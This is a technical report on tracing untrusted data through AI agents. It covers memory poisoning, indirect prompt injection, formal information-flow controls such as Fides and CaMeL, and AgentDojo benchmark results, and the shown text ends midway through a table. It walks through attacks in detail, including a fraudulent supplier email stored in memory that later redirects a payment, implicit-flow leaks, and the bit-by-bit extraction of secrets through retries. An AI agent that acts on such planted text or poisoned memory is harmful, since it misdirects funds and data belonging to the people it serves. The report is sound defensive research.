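# Tracing tainted data through a deployed AI agent: controls, logging practice and priority among security measures

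## What tainted data is and how it moves through an agent's working life

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, update a record or send a payment. Much of the text an agent handles comes from people outside the organisation that runs it. Data is tainted if it came from, or was influenced by, a source the operator does not trust. The term comes from older software security, where programmers marked text typed by users as tainted to stop it from reaching a database command unchecked.

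Most tainted data is harmless. Supplier invoices, customer complaints and web pages are tainted in this sense, and an agent that refused to read them would be useless. The trouble starts when tainted data determines a decision that its author has no right to make, and an agent with a memory can let that happen weeks after it read the text. Organisations that deploy agents therefore need to know which controls for tracking tainted data are in use, how those controls rank against measures such as least privilege (giving software only the permissions its task needs), isolation and human approval, and how to log the data's path so that someone can retrace it.

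### The parts of an agent, and an example

The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), defines an agent system as at least one generative model and "scaffolding", the conventional software that gives the model tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

The model only continues text. The operator writes standing instructions, the user adds a request, and the scaffolding joins the two into one input. When the model's output contains a tool request, the scaffolding runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The text available to the model at one time is its context window, which *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) treats as short-term memory because it vanishes with the session. The agent memory that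 matters for taint is long-term memory, which consists of stored text or records that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones.

Suppose an accounts agent at a mid-sized firm can read a shared mailbox, keep notes in memory and submit bank transfers. On 2 March an email arrives, apparently from a regular supplier. The sender writes that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent saves the number to memory in a note labelled "new bank details", which nobody reviews. On 16 March a clerk asks the agent to pay the supplier's outstanding invoice, which is genuine. The agent searches its memory, finds the note and sends the money to the new account. By then the email is no longer in the agent's context window, and the clerk never saw it. If a fraudster wrote the email, the firm has lost the money.

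Researchers have built similar cases. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an email that falsely announces that a colleague's address has changed; the agent stores the new address and later sends the user's mail there. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory can store the request as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice.

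### Why a model does not keep data and instructions apart

In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. In a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply.

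SQL injection is a similar problem that database engineers have solved. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers now prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, as a parameterised query, so the database engine never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent place for this barrier. David C explains that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve this problem.

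Developers mark the boundaries by wrapping outside text in delimiters, tagging each passage with a role such as "user" or "tool", and adding warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer a reason. They measured how models internally represent the speaker of a passage and found that the style of the text outweighed its tag. Better models may not solve the problem. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found no stronger separation in larger or better models, though the models it tested are now several generations old and it had to use the system prompt and user prompt as stand-ins for instructions and data.

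Even a perfect separator would not be enough, because agents often need to follow instructions they find during a task, such as the steps in a manual or the description of a tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three US universities and elsewhere, therefore asks for a deterministic mechanism that decides when following a new instruction is safe. And the accounts email contains no instruction, only a claim about a bank account, which a model could believe even if it never obeyed strangers.

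### Sources, sinks and labels

The terms "source" and "sink", used to trace tainted data, predate language models. A source is where data enters the agent, here the mailbox. A sink is where data can cause an effect, such as a payment or an outgoing message. The same data may be fine at one sink and dangerous at another. The agent can safely summarise the supplier's email for the clerk, but the account number in it should not reach the payment tool without a check.

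A label is a tag attached to data. An integrity label states how far the operator trusts the data, and a confidentiality label states who may see it. Taint tracking automatically passes labels from inputs to everything derived from them while the agent runs. Information-flow control adds rules that allow or forbid an action based on the labels of the data behind it. Both need a rule, defined in the formal models, for combining labels when one output draws on several inputs. Taint tracing is a different activity in which people, usually at design time, map the paths by which untrusted data can travel through a workflow. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) uses the term in *Securing Agentic AI*, its guidance for agents issued in June 2026.

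In ordinary programs, taint moves mostly by copying, and software can follow a copied string, but agents reword what they read. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) lists semantic transformation, causal influence on decisions and persistence through memory as routes that a tracker has to cover in addition to the transfer of content. Influence on decisions is particularly hard to track. Suppose the supplier's email mentions a late-payment penalty, and the agent pays a week early because of it. The payment order repeats no text from the email, yet the email changed what the agent did. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

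Taint also has to be removable, or every label would end up as "untrusted" and the labels would be useless. Endorsement is a deliberate, recorded decision by a person or a check to treat tainted data as trusted. In the accounts case, the clerk could call the supplier on a number already on file and record the confirmation. Saving a note to memory does not endorse it, although an agent without labels treats the saved note much as if it had been endorsed.

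### Activity log, trace and provenance

An activity log lists what happened, in order. A trace links the model calls, tool calls and results of one task through a shared identifier. Provenance is the recorded history of where a piece of data came from, what changed it and where it went. RAND's *Data Provenance* quotes a similar definition from IBM. For the payment of 16 March, the three records would contain quite different information.

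| Record | What it holds in the accounts case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Email read and note saved on 2 March; note retrieved and payment sent on 16 March | Whether the account number came from the note, the invoice or the clerk |
| Trace | The clerk's request, the memory search and the payment, under one identifier | Everything from 2 March, which belongs to another task |
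| Provenance | The path of the account number from email to note to payment | Whether the email was honest |

The gap in the second row matters most for memory. A trace ends with its task, so an investigator can follow a note from the task that read it back to the session that wrote it only if the note includes a reference to that session.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes logs, which record what happened, from graphs of an agent's execution, which show what depended on what. (The survey uses "trace" more loosely than this report does, for any recorded artifact of a run.) It also grades the links in such a graph by how they were obtained. The scaffolding can log directly that a step used a certain note, but even finer logging can't establish that the payment would have gone elsewhere without the note, because that run never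 took place. To establish that, an investigator has to replay the task with the note removed, or the operator has to have tracked the flow at the time. The weakest links are those the agent reports about itself, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

Data can also influence an action without justifying it, as a false memory can in Wang and colleagues' scheme. A record that merges influence and justification hides the case a fraud investigator is looking for.

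### Where taint enters, persists and drops out of view

Taint can enter during set-up, when operators connect tools and install add-ons that come with plain-language descriptions the agent is supposed to follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with the web, where a browser loads most scripts from an explicit address. The source of an instruction to an agent is much harder to establish.

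The origin of a message is easiest to record when the agent reads it, because the mail server has the sender's address and the scaffolding has just made the call that fetched the message. RAND, citing the company Cleanlab, also places the start of origin tracking at the point where a system takes in data. Once the text is in the context window with everything else, the model's output may draw on any of it.

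Tainted data can also enter through tool results, which is less obvious. Wang and colleagues list database entries and responses from other companies' services as carriers of indirect prompt injection, along with web pages and emails. If suppliers fill in their own contact details on a portal, the firm's supplier database holds tainted text. An operator who labels data by the system that holds it will mark the database as internal and trusted, so the suppliers' text is no longer tracked as tainted even though nobody has checked it.

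The agent then writes the data to memory, usually in different words. According to Torres and colleagues, an agent stores an interaction as a summary, extracted facts, a useful sequence of steps or verbatim text, depending on its design, and current agents tend to keep every interaction. Yang and colleagues sort the data that survives into exact copies, transformed versions that keep the meaning, and fragments. In the accounts case, the concern is a transformed version. "A sender using the supplier's name claims that the bank details have changed" becomes "new bank details", which omits both the sender and the doubt about the claim. Wang and colleagues propose recording each write's source type, time, authoring agent, supporting evidence, the operation that transformed it, a confidence level and an update history. Without this information, a later check can examine only the note's wording,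 which looks fine.

When the agent retrieves the note, it places it beside more trusted text than before. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the scaffolding fetches relevant memories before each session and places them next to the user's request. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports that agents retrieve long-term entries without verifying their origin. Retrieval can also happen long after the note was stored. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies false memories that lie dormant and resurface across several later conversations.

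Taint can also multiply. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where later sessions write new entries with the same content. After paying the invoice, the accounts agent may well save a second note, "paid supplier at new account, successful", which records the agent's own experience and appears to confirm the first. An administrator who then deletes only the note of 2 March would leave the second one in memory.

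Delegation removes more context. Suppose the accounts agent hands the transfer to a payments sub-agent with a message containing only the amount and the account number. The sub-agent receives what looks like an ordinary instruction from another agent, and neither the email nor the note is in its context window. Unless the message carries a label, controls inside the sub-agent will treat the instruction as untainted. Wang and colleagues found far fewer works on provenance between agents than on tool use or memory.

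The end of an agent's life has had even less attention. In January 2026, NIST asked respondents how to patch and update agents over their lifecycle and how far methods for undoing unwanted actions had progressed, but it gave no guidance on either question. The earlier stages suggest some of the hazards. A firm that moves an agent's notes to a new memory system may lose their labels if the new system has no field for them. When a firm retires an agent, it may pass the memory to a successor but delete the old logs on schedule, leaving no record of the notes' history.

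### Four jobs a control can do

Products and papers in this field tend to promise "protection against prompt injection", a phrase that covers four separate jobs: detecting tainted data on entry, carrying its label forward, blocking or escalating an action, and reconstructing the data's path afterwards.

Detection happens at the source. A filter may look for hidden instructions, or score a document by how trustworthy its origin seems. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Looking for instructions also fails on the accounts email, where a filter will find none. Such a filter can reliably record only that the text came from outside.

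Taint tracking carries the label forward. It does not block anything by itself, but it makes the origin of the account number available on 16 March, when the payment tool needs it.

The system blocks or escalates an action at the sink. A rule might hold any payment whose account number derives from an unendorsed email and refer it to a person for review. A coarser rule, which David C credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, lowers the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an agent reading a stranger's email would have no payment tool. If the coarser rule applies only to the current session, it misses the accounts case, because on 16 March the agent is reading its own notes.

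Reconstruction begins after something has gone wrong. An investigator wants to trace the payment back to the email, then trace forward to every other note and payment the email affected. NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' system, rebuilds such paths from the records of finished runs. Those records have to survive until the investigation, ideally in a tamper-evident log, in which an auditor can detect any later change or deletion.

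A firm could have stopped the payment without doing most of this. Accounts departments can require a person to confirm every first payment to a new account without using labels or tracking, or knowing anything about language models. That is a serious argument for putting human approval first, but the check depends on what the approver can see. If the request says only "new bank details, from memory", a clerk has little reason to refuse it. If it also included the email of 2 March, with its sender's address, the clerk would know whom to ring.

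## Formal models: what tracking labels can guarantee

A rule that holds payments to unverified accounts works only if the account number still carries its label when it reaches the payment tool. In the accounts case, the label has to stay attached through extraction, a memory write, two weeks in storage and retrieval. Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on rules for carrying labels through steps like these, and in the past two years several groups have adapted the rules to agents and proved theorems about them. Each proof covers only some kinds of flow and depends on assumptions that the operator has to make true, including one about memory that is easy to break.

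### The lattice of labels

In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, assigned every file, variable and user of a computer system to a security class, in effect a label, and defined an order on the classes that states where data may go. Agent researchers write the order as A ⊑ B, which *ACE* (2025), a security design for models connected to apps, reads as "may flow into". For confidentiality, public ⊑ secret: public data may enter a secret file, but secret data may not enter a public one. For integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted: trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not enter a place reserved for trusted data. (Denning's examples concern secrets. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the integrity rule to Biba and draw that half of the order the other way up, which changes the symbols but not the rule.)

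Agent designs commonly give each value a pair of labels, one for integrity (i) and one for confidentiality (c). When an output draws on two inputs, its label is their join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that both inputs may flow into:

(i₁, c₁) ⊔ (i₂, c₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, c₁ ⊔ c₂)

The output is only as trusted as its least trusted input, and as restricted as its most restricted one. A summary of a trusted, public price list and an untrusted, secret email is untrusted and secret. A confidentiality label can also name the permitted readers, and the join then keeps only the readers permitted by both inputs. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

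Write λ(x) for the label of x. Denning's rule is that a value computed from a₁ to aₙ may enter b only if

λ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(aₙ) ⊑ λ(b)

A sink such as the payment tool has a fixed label, so the system tests this condition and refuses the flow if it fails. A stored note's label varies with its contents, so the system instead raises λ(b) until the condition holds. Denning pointed out that the system can't always raise labels, because an uncleared user could then gain clearance by opening a top-secret file. Similarly, a payment tool whose label rose to fit its input would accept any account number.

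She derived the lattice structure from the requirement that the rules be consistent. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, the rules must also permit A to C, because anyone could get around a ban on A to C by going through B. A sequence of permitted steps is therefore permitted as a whole, so an agent's software can check one tool call at a time without analysing the entire run, as long as every object keeps its label between steps.

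### How Fides checks a tool call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model and Fides, an experimental planner from Microsoft. In the paper, a planner is the code that selects the next action after each message, which can be to query the model, call a tool, or finish. A loop around the planner carries out the action and manages the labels.

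1. Every message and tool result enters with a label. The operator's instructions and the user's request count as trusted and public by default. A tool can label each field of its result separately, so an email's timestamp may be trusted while its body is not.
2. When the planner queries the model, the loop gives the reply the join of all the labels in the model's input, because it cannot track precisely which passages the model used.
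3. If the reply requests a tool call, the loop checks a policy before it runs the tool.
4. If the call passes, the loop runs the tool and labels the result with the join of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read. Stored data that the tool may write gets the same label.

One basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the join of the call's own label and the labels of its arguments is trusted. The call's own label comes from the text the model had in its input when it requested the call. The other policy allows data out through a channel only if everyone who reads the channel is permitted to read the data.

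With these rules alone, one untrusted email makes every later tool call untrusted, because its text enters the conversation history and each call inherits the history's label. To prevent this, Fides compares each field of a tool result with the history's current label. If adding the field would raise that label, Fides stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to a tool by name, and the loop then fills in the value and its original label. The choice of tool can therefore stay trusted even when an argument is untrusted.

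When the planner's next step depends on the hidden text, the planner can send a question and the variable to an isolated model that has no tools. The planner also specifies the type of the answer, and constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing text outside a given format, enforces that type. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. The isolated model returns yes or no, so the emails can influence the planner by only a single bit. A second query then extracts the date and participants into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. Fides adds the type to the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer and still refuse untrusted free text.

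### The guarantee and its assumptions

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of taint tracking can enforce a property known as explicit secrecy, along with safety rules about which sequences of actions may occur. Take any partial run of the agent, and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. For any two stores d₁ and d₂ that agree on everything public, explicit secrecy requires that

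g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public.

If the sequence of tool calls is held fixed, changing a secret cannot change anything public. This definition covers confidentiality, but Costa and colleagues conclude that taint tracking can also enforce integrity, meaning that changing untrusted text cannot change the contents of anything reserved for trusted data. Because both properties hold the sequence of calls fixed, secrets and untrusted text may still influence which calls the agent makes. A stronger property, noninterference, would rule that out, but Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would in effect forbid calling any tool that may write public data after any tool that may have read a secret.

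The proof assumes a deterministic model and ignores timing. The threat model treats the user's messages, the language model, the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions as trustworthy, and assumes that attackers can observe the effects of certain tool calls but not the model's inputs and outputs. The loop computes labels from declarations of which stored data each tool may read and write, so those declarations must also be correct. The proof does not cover a malicious add-on with a misleading description. Girrens and Wang offer an optional mode, based on ACE, that plans from the user's request alone and then matches the plan to installed tools, but the matching often failed in their tests.

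By design, Fides also does not prevent some harms. If a hotel review contains an instruction to praise a certain place, the agent may repeat the praise to the user. The policies don't block this because no tool call changes and no secret leaks. The text keeps its untrusted label, which an interface could display.

### CaMeL writes the program first

In CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), a model writes the whole program before the agent reads anything untrusted. A privileged model turns the user's request into restricted Python code, which an interpreter runs, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design. A quarantined model without tools extracts values from untrusted text. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their records and returns "allow"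 or "deny".

For the payment of 16 March, the program could have three lines, which fetch the approved invoice, find the supplier's bank details in memory and make the payment. Text in the note cannot add a fourth line. But the program still passes the account number from memory to the payment, and a fixed program does not protect against a false number. CaMeL relies on its policies for that protection, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL performs no data-flow checks when those policies are switched off.

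Fides decides one step at a time, so it can respond to a trusted result or a one-bit answer that nobody planned for. A CaMeL program can branch only in ways its author foresaw. According to Girrens and Wang, CaMeL's policies are more expressive because they can require a particular argument to come from a particular source. But the protection depends on someone having written a correct and complete policy for each tool.

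CaMeL also lacks a soundness theorem comparable to the one for Fides. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection make it hard to analyse a program's flows before it runs. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) instead built a small programming language for agents and proved theorems that hold for every program in it, including those a model writes during the run.

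### The accounts payment with labels

In this example, T means trusted, U means untrusted and "int" means internal to the firm. The operator has told the agent to save the payment details from every supplier email, so the agent does not need to read an email to decide whether to store something. A Fides-style agent whose memory keeps labels would work as follows.

| Date | Step | Label | What the software does |
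|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Operator's instruction opens the session | (T, int) | History starts at (T, int) |
| 2 March | Mail tool returns the supplier's email | (U, int) | Hides the body in a variable; history stays (T, int) |
| 2 March | Isolated model extracts the account number | (T, int) ⊔ (U, int) = (U, int) | Puts the number in a second variable |
| 2 March | Agent saves the number to memory | (U, int) | Stores the number and its label together |
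| 16 March | Clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice | (T, int) | A new history starts at (T, int) |
| 16 March | Agent looks up the amount the clerk approved | (T, int) | Adds the amount to the history |
| 16 March | Memory search returns the note | (U, int) | Restores the label and hides the number in a variable |
| 16 March | Agent requests the payment | (T, int) ⊔ (T, int) ⊔ (U, int) = (U, int) | Refuses, because the payment tool requires T |

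The last join causes the refusal. The request to pay and the amount are both trusted, but one untrusted argument makes the whole action untrusted. Confidentiality plays no part, since the bank may receive internal payment data.

That result depends on the policy checking the labels of a call's arguments. In their benchmark tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for sending money, which checks only the label of the call itself, since many legitimate tasks pass outside data to a tool. The looser policy would allow the fraudulent payment, because the clerk asked for a payment, the model chose the payment tool without seeing the email, and the false account number arrived in a hidden variable. A Fides deployment can therefore resist every injected instruction in a test and still pay a fraudster if one line of its configuration sets the looser policy. The paper gives a finer rule for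 messages, which requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted body. An equivalent rule for payments would require a trusted account number but allow an untrusted reference text.

The result also depends on how the memory handles labels. Suppose the store is a plain text file with no field for labels, and the operator has configured the memory tool as an internal, trusted source. On 16 March the search returns the account number as (T, int), so Fides does not hide it. The join for the payment is also (T, int), and the policy allows the transfer. The planner and the policy check have both worked correctly. The theorem holds for each session, given its starting labels, but nothing connects the label at the end of the first session to the label at the start of the second.

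Denning described the same failure in 1976. She split a short leaking program into two processes that run one after the other and share a variable. When the first process ends, its own label disappears, so the second treats the shared variable as public and outputs a secret without a label. An agent's sessions are processes of this kind, with its memory as the shared variable.

An operator could instead treat every unlabelled note as untrusted, which would stop the fraud but also stop the agent from acting on anything the clerk had told it to remember. A store that keeps labels is a better repair. Girrens and Wang designed one, as part of a system named SPA, for a similar case in which an agent stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. The store keeps each item's value, label and short description separately. The model that plans Tuesday's work receives only the description, which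 an earlier planner wrote from trusted inputs. The description shows that an invoice exists without including any of the sender's text. At run time, an explicit retrieval step supplies the value and restores its original label.

### Influence without copying

The late-payment penalty in the supplier's email caused an implicit flow, which Fides catches if the model reads the email directly. The email makes the conversation history untrusted, the request to pay inherits that label, and the policy blocks it. Because the loop gives each reply the combined labels of everything in the model's input, it tracks data that influences the choice of action as well as data that is copied.

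An action that the agent does not take is harder to label. Denning gave the example "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who inspects b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even when the assignment never ran. A program that she took from Fenton turns this into a complete leak:

```
b := false;  c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose a is secret and the system raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it. If a is true, the program skips the second line, so c stays false and public. The third line then tests c and sets b to true. If a is false, c becomes true and secret, the program skips the assignment in the third line, and b stays false. Either way, b ends up equal to a, with a public label. If a is untrusted instead of secret, the same program lets whoever controls a determine the value of b, which the system still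 labels trusted.

Memory makes the effects of such omissions last. Suppose the agent must write a "hold payment" note whenever a supplier dispute is open, and a fraudster's email leads it to conclude that the dispute is over. It writes no note, so there is nothing to label. Two weeks later the agent finds no hold and pays, having consulted only data labelled as trusted.

Garby and colleagues found Fenton's leak in CaMeL, where a program can reveal whether an account balance exceeds a threshold by leaving a variable unchanged. Several remedies are known. Denning proposed analysing the program beforehand and raising the label of every variable that a skipped branch could have changed. For memory, this would mean keeping a hold field for every supplier and marking the field untrusted after any session in which an outside email could have affected it. SPA keeps a label for the current branch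 that includes the label of the condition that led there, and joins this branch label to every step inside. Its checker examines both branches before anything runs, and later steps cannot use a variable set inside a branch. The LLMbda interpreter stops a run that tries to add to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret.

With such rules in place, Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for their whole language, which means that a result with a given label depends only on inputs with that label or a lower one. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and the theorems apply to the same interpreter that calls the model. So working agents can have the property that Costa and colleagues thought too restrictive, although Garby and colleagues tested their LLMbda agent only on the banking tasks, one of four suites in the benchmark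 that both groups used.

Their theorem allows one leak: a secret may still affect whether a run finishes, and an observer can learn something from that. The statistical distance between what an observer sees in two runs that differ only in secrets is at most the average probability that the runs fail to finish. A single run may give away a bit, which most security models tolerate. Retries are more dangerous. CaMeL runs its program inside an ordinary loop that tries again after an error, and this loop carries no labels, so an attacker could extract an entire secret one bit at a time by repeating the attempt. Garby and colleagues let the model practise on an artificial version of the outside world until its program works, and only then run the program on real data. SPA goes further and gives the planner one attempt, with no feedback if the checker rejects the plan.

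### When everything is tainted

A join never makes an output more trusted than its inputs. If an agent reads outside mail every day and writes notes about it, those notes will be untrusted, and so will any plans and further notes based on them, until every item has the same label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

Hiding text in variables or confining it to a sub-agent slows the process. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a sub-agent use tools until it reads untrusted data. The rules then restrict the sub-agent, while the main agent's label stays the same. Neither method weakens the guarantee.

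Other proposals are meant to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues cite work by Siddiqui and others (2024) that looks for the subset of the input that influenced a reply, generates the reply again from that subset alone, and labels it accordingly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels, which estimate how much information an output carries about each input. An operator who used them would have to decide how much information from a fraudster's message a payment order may carry, and there's no obvious threshold. These estimates seem better suited to deciding which actions a person should review than to releasing payments automatically.

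For some tasks no refinement helps, because the user wants untrusted data to determine a sensitive action. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. Many of the banking tasks that Fides failed were similar, such as reading a file and carrying out the instructions in it. The problem can be common. In a test of SPA with several sessions per task and no attacker, turning on the label checks cut the share of completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because the plans passed untrusted results to tools that required trusted ones.

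### Wrong labels at the source

All these theorems take the initial labels as given. If the operator labels a fraudster's email as trusted, the system will carry that label to the payment tool.

In the Fides tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gives a clean test of the planner, but no operator has a list of the fields that future attackers will use. In one case, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The text fields of the transactions were untrusted and hidden, but the amounts counted as trusted. The agent changed the password because one amount looked high, and this broke no policy. But whoever initiates a transaction chooses its amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger a password change by making a large payment.

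Operators have some evidence to base labels on. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from a known maintainer could justify a less restrictive label. These checks establish who sent something, so they would not help the accounts firm if the fraudster had broken into the supplier's real mailbox. Costa and colleagues also mention upgrading a document to trusted after a prompt-injection classifier has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Even a classifier that works correctly could pass the supplier's email, because a fraudulent email need not contain a prompt injection.

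Labels that name their sources are easier to correct than labels with only two values. CaMeL records where each value came from, and *Language-Based Agent Control* gives an example in which reading a web page changes the integrity label to the name of the site. If the firm later learns that a supplier's mailbox was compromised in March, it can search the agent's memory for every note with that mailbox in its label. It could not pick out those notes if the labels recorded only T or U.

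### Endorsement

In the LLMbda language, a programmer writes "endorse" around a value to lower its integrity label to a stated level, and an auditor can find the word in the code. Garby and colleagues criticise Fides for building its exceptions into the tracking, because a reviewer then cannot tell whether a value the system let through was a harmless exception or a real leak. They also proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot turn a secret into public data, whatever an attacker puts in that untrusted data.

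A common justification for endorsing a value is that it has few possible contents. If an isolated model sorts an email into one of eight categories, the sender can influence the result by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, too little to carry an injected instruction. Fides's yes-or-no answers rely on the same reasoning, although Costa and colleagues did not use typed answers in their tests. The argument fails for the supplier's email because an eight-digit account number carries about 27 bits. It would work if the agent could choose only among accounts that the firm had already verified, since the sender could then at most redirect the payment to another of the supplier's real accounts. However, the number of bits is a poor guide to the damage, because a false yes to the one-bit question "Is the dispute settled?" releases the money.

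Who makes the endorsements also matters. Garby and colleagues let the model write them into its program because it does so before reading any outside data, but they concede that overuse would let attacks through. In the accounts case, the clerk's request might lead the model to endorse whatever bank details it later finds in memory, since the payment can't go ahead otherwise. An attacker could profit from that decision without influencing it.

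The clerk's phone call to the supplier provides evidence that no label contains. The endorsement should cover only the account number in the email, and the store should keep the clerk's name, the date and the reason with the new label. Notes that the agent derived from the number before the call keep their untrusted labels until someone endorses them too or the agent rederives them.

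## Benchmark tests of controls that block actions based on untrusted data

A proof can show that an untrusted account number never reaches the payment tool, but not how many genuine invoices the agent will still pay. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which put an agent in a simulated office or bank and plant an attacker's text in the data it reads. Controls based on labels stop nearly all the planted instructions in these tests. They also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes, by anywhere from a few percent to more than half, and some measures that sacrifice fewer tasks score almost as well under the same conditions.

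### How an AgentDojo test works

Most of the published figures come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments (an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank), with about 70 tools and 97 user tasks.

A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a named file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task from the same environment, which gives 16 × 9 = 144 pairs for the bank and 629 overall. Newer versions have over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). For each pair, the software writes the attack text into a placeholder in an email, file or web page that the agent must read. After each run, fixed code checks the environment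 to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The benchmark also measures the share of user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. The standard attack is a note, supposedly from the user, telling the agent to do something else first. This attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it used the correct names for the user and the model, and in about 23% when one name was wrong.

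Attack success and task completion have to be read together, since an agent that does nothing resists every attack but completes no tasks. In a test of three guards on 32 tasks, *CT0* (2026) reports that one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 in 64 runs, but also cut completed tasks from 23 to 13. A fixed pattern-matching rule stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. For the same reason, Girrens and Wang report how many of their runs got as far as executing a plan.

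### How RTBAS decides what an action depends on

Fides treats everything the model has read as a possible influence on its next step. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that most of a conversation has no bearing on the next step. Its system divides the history into regions, such as one email or one field of a tool result, and labels each one.

1. A dependency screener picks out the regions that the next step needs.
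2. The software joins the labels of those regions.
3. It blanks out every region whose label is more restrictive than that join.
4. The model reads what is left and requests a tool call.
5. If the tool's policy accepts the joined label, the call runs. Otherwise the software asks the user.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. In one, a second language model reads the history, where numbered markers surround each region, and lists the regions it classifies as relevant. The other uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each word of a model's output depends on each word of its input. The agent drafts its next message, a small open model computes the scores for that draft, and a neural network uses them to predict whether each region is relevant. The network was right 81% of the time on test data.

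That error rate is tolerable because a mistake by the screener hinders the task without weakening security. If the screener overlooks an untrusted email that matters, the third step removes the email, so the model cannot follow it. If the screener includes an irrelevant one, the user gets an unnecessary question. However, once one untrusted region counts as relevant, every other region with the same label also stays visible, including any that contains an attack. Protection then depends on the policy check and on the person who answers the question.

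In the accounts case, the payment of 16 March depends on the note with the new account number, so RTBAS would stop and prompt the clerk, provided the note had kept its label. If the agent had also read a stranger's newsletter that morning, the newsletter would not hold up a payment to an account number the clerk had typed in, although it would under the Fides rules alone if no text were hidden.

### RTBAS and Fides with GPT-4o

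Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 629 task-attack pairs and skipped every tool call that would have needed user confirmation. RTBAS stopped all attacks that broke its policy. In one office case, an attack got around the labels because the planted text was in a passage labelled as the user's own writing.

Zhong and colleagues' headline figure is a loss of 2% of completed tasks, but they measured it under attack, when injections also cause the undefended agent to fail tasks. Without attacks, the loss was 10% with the model as judge and 7.4% with the attention screener. RTBAS did much worse in the Slack environment, completing only 22% of tasks with the judge and 33% with the screener. Many of those tasks consist of reading a website and acting on it, which Zhong and colleagues consider unsafe without a person's approval.

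RTBAS also roughly doubles token use, running time and price. On the banking tasks, the average number of tokens rose from 2,710 to 5,852 with the judge and 5,049 with the attention screener. Time per task rose from 4.4 seconds to 9.7 with the judge and 8.7 with the attention screener, and the price rose from about 1.5 cents to about 3 cents.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on the same benchmark and model, with an attack that names the exact tools the agent should call. The table gives five-run averages for the number of successful attacks and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

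| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
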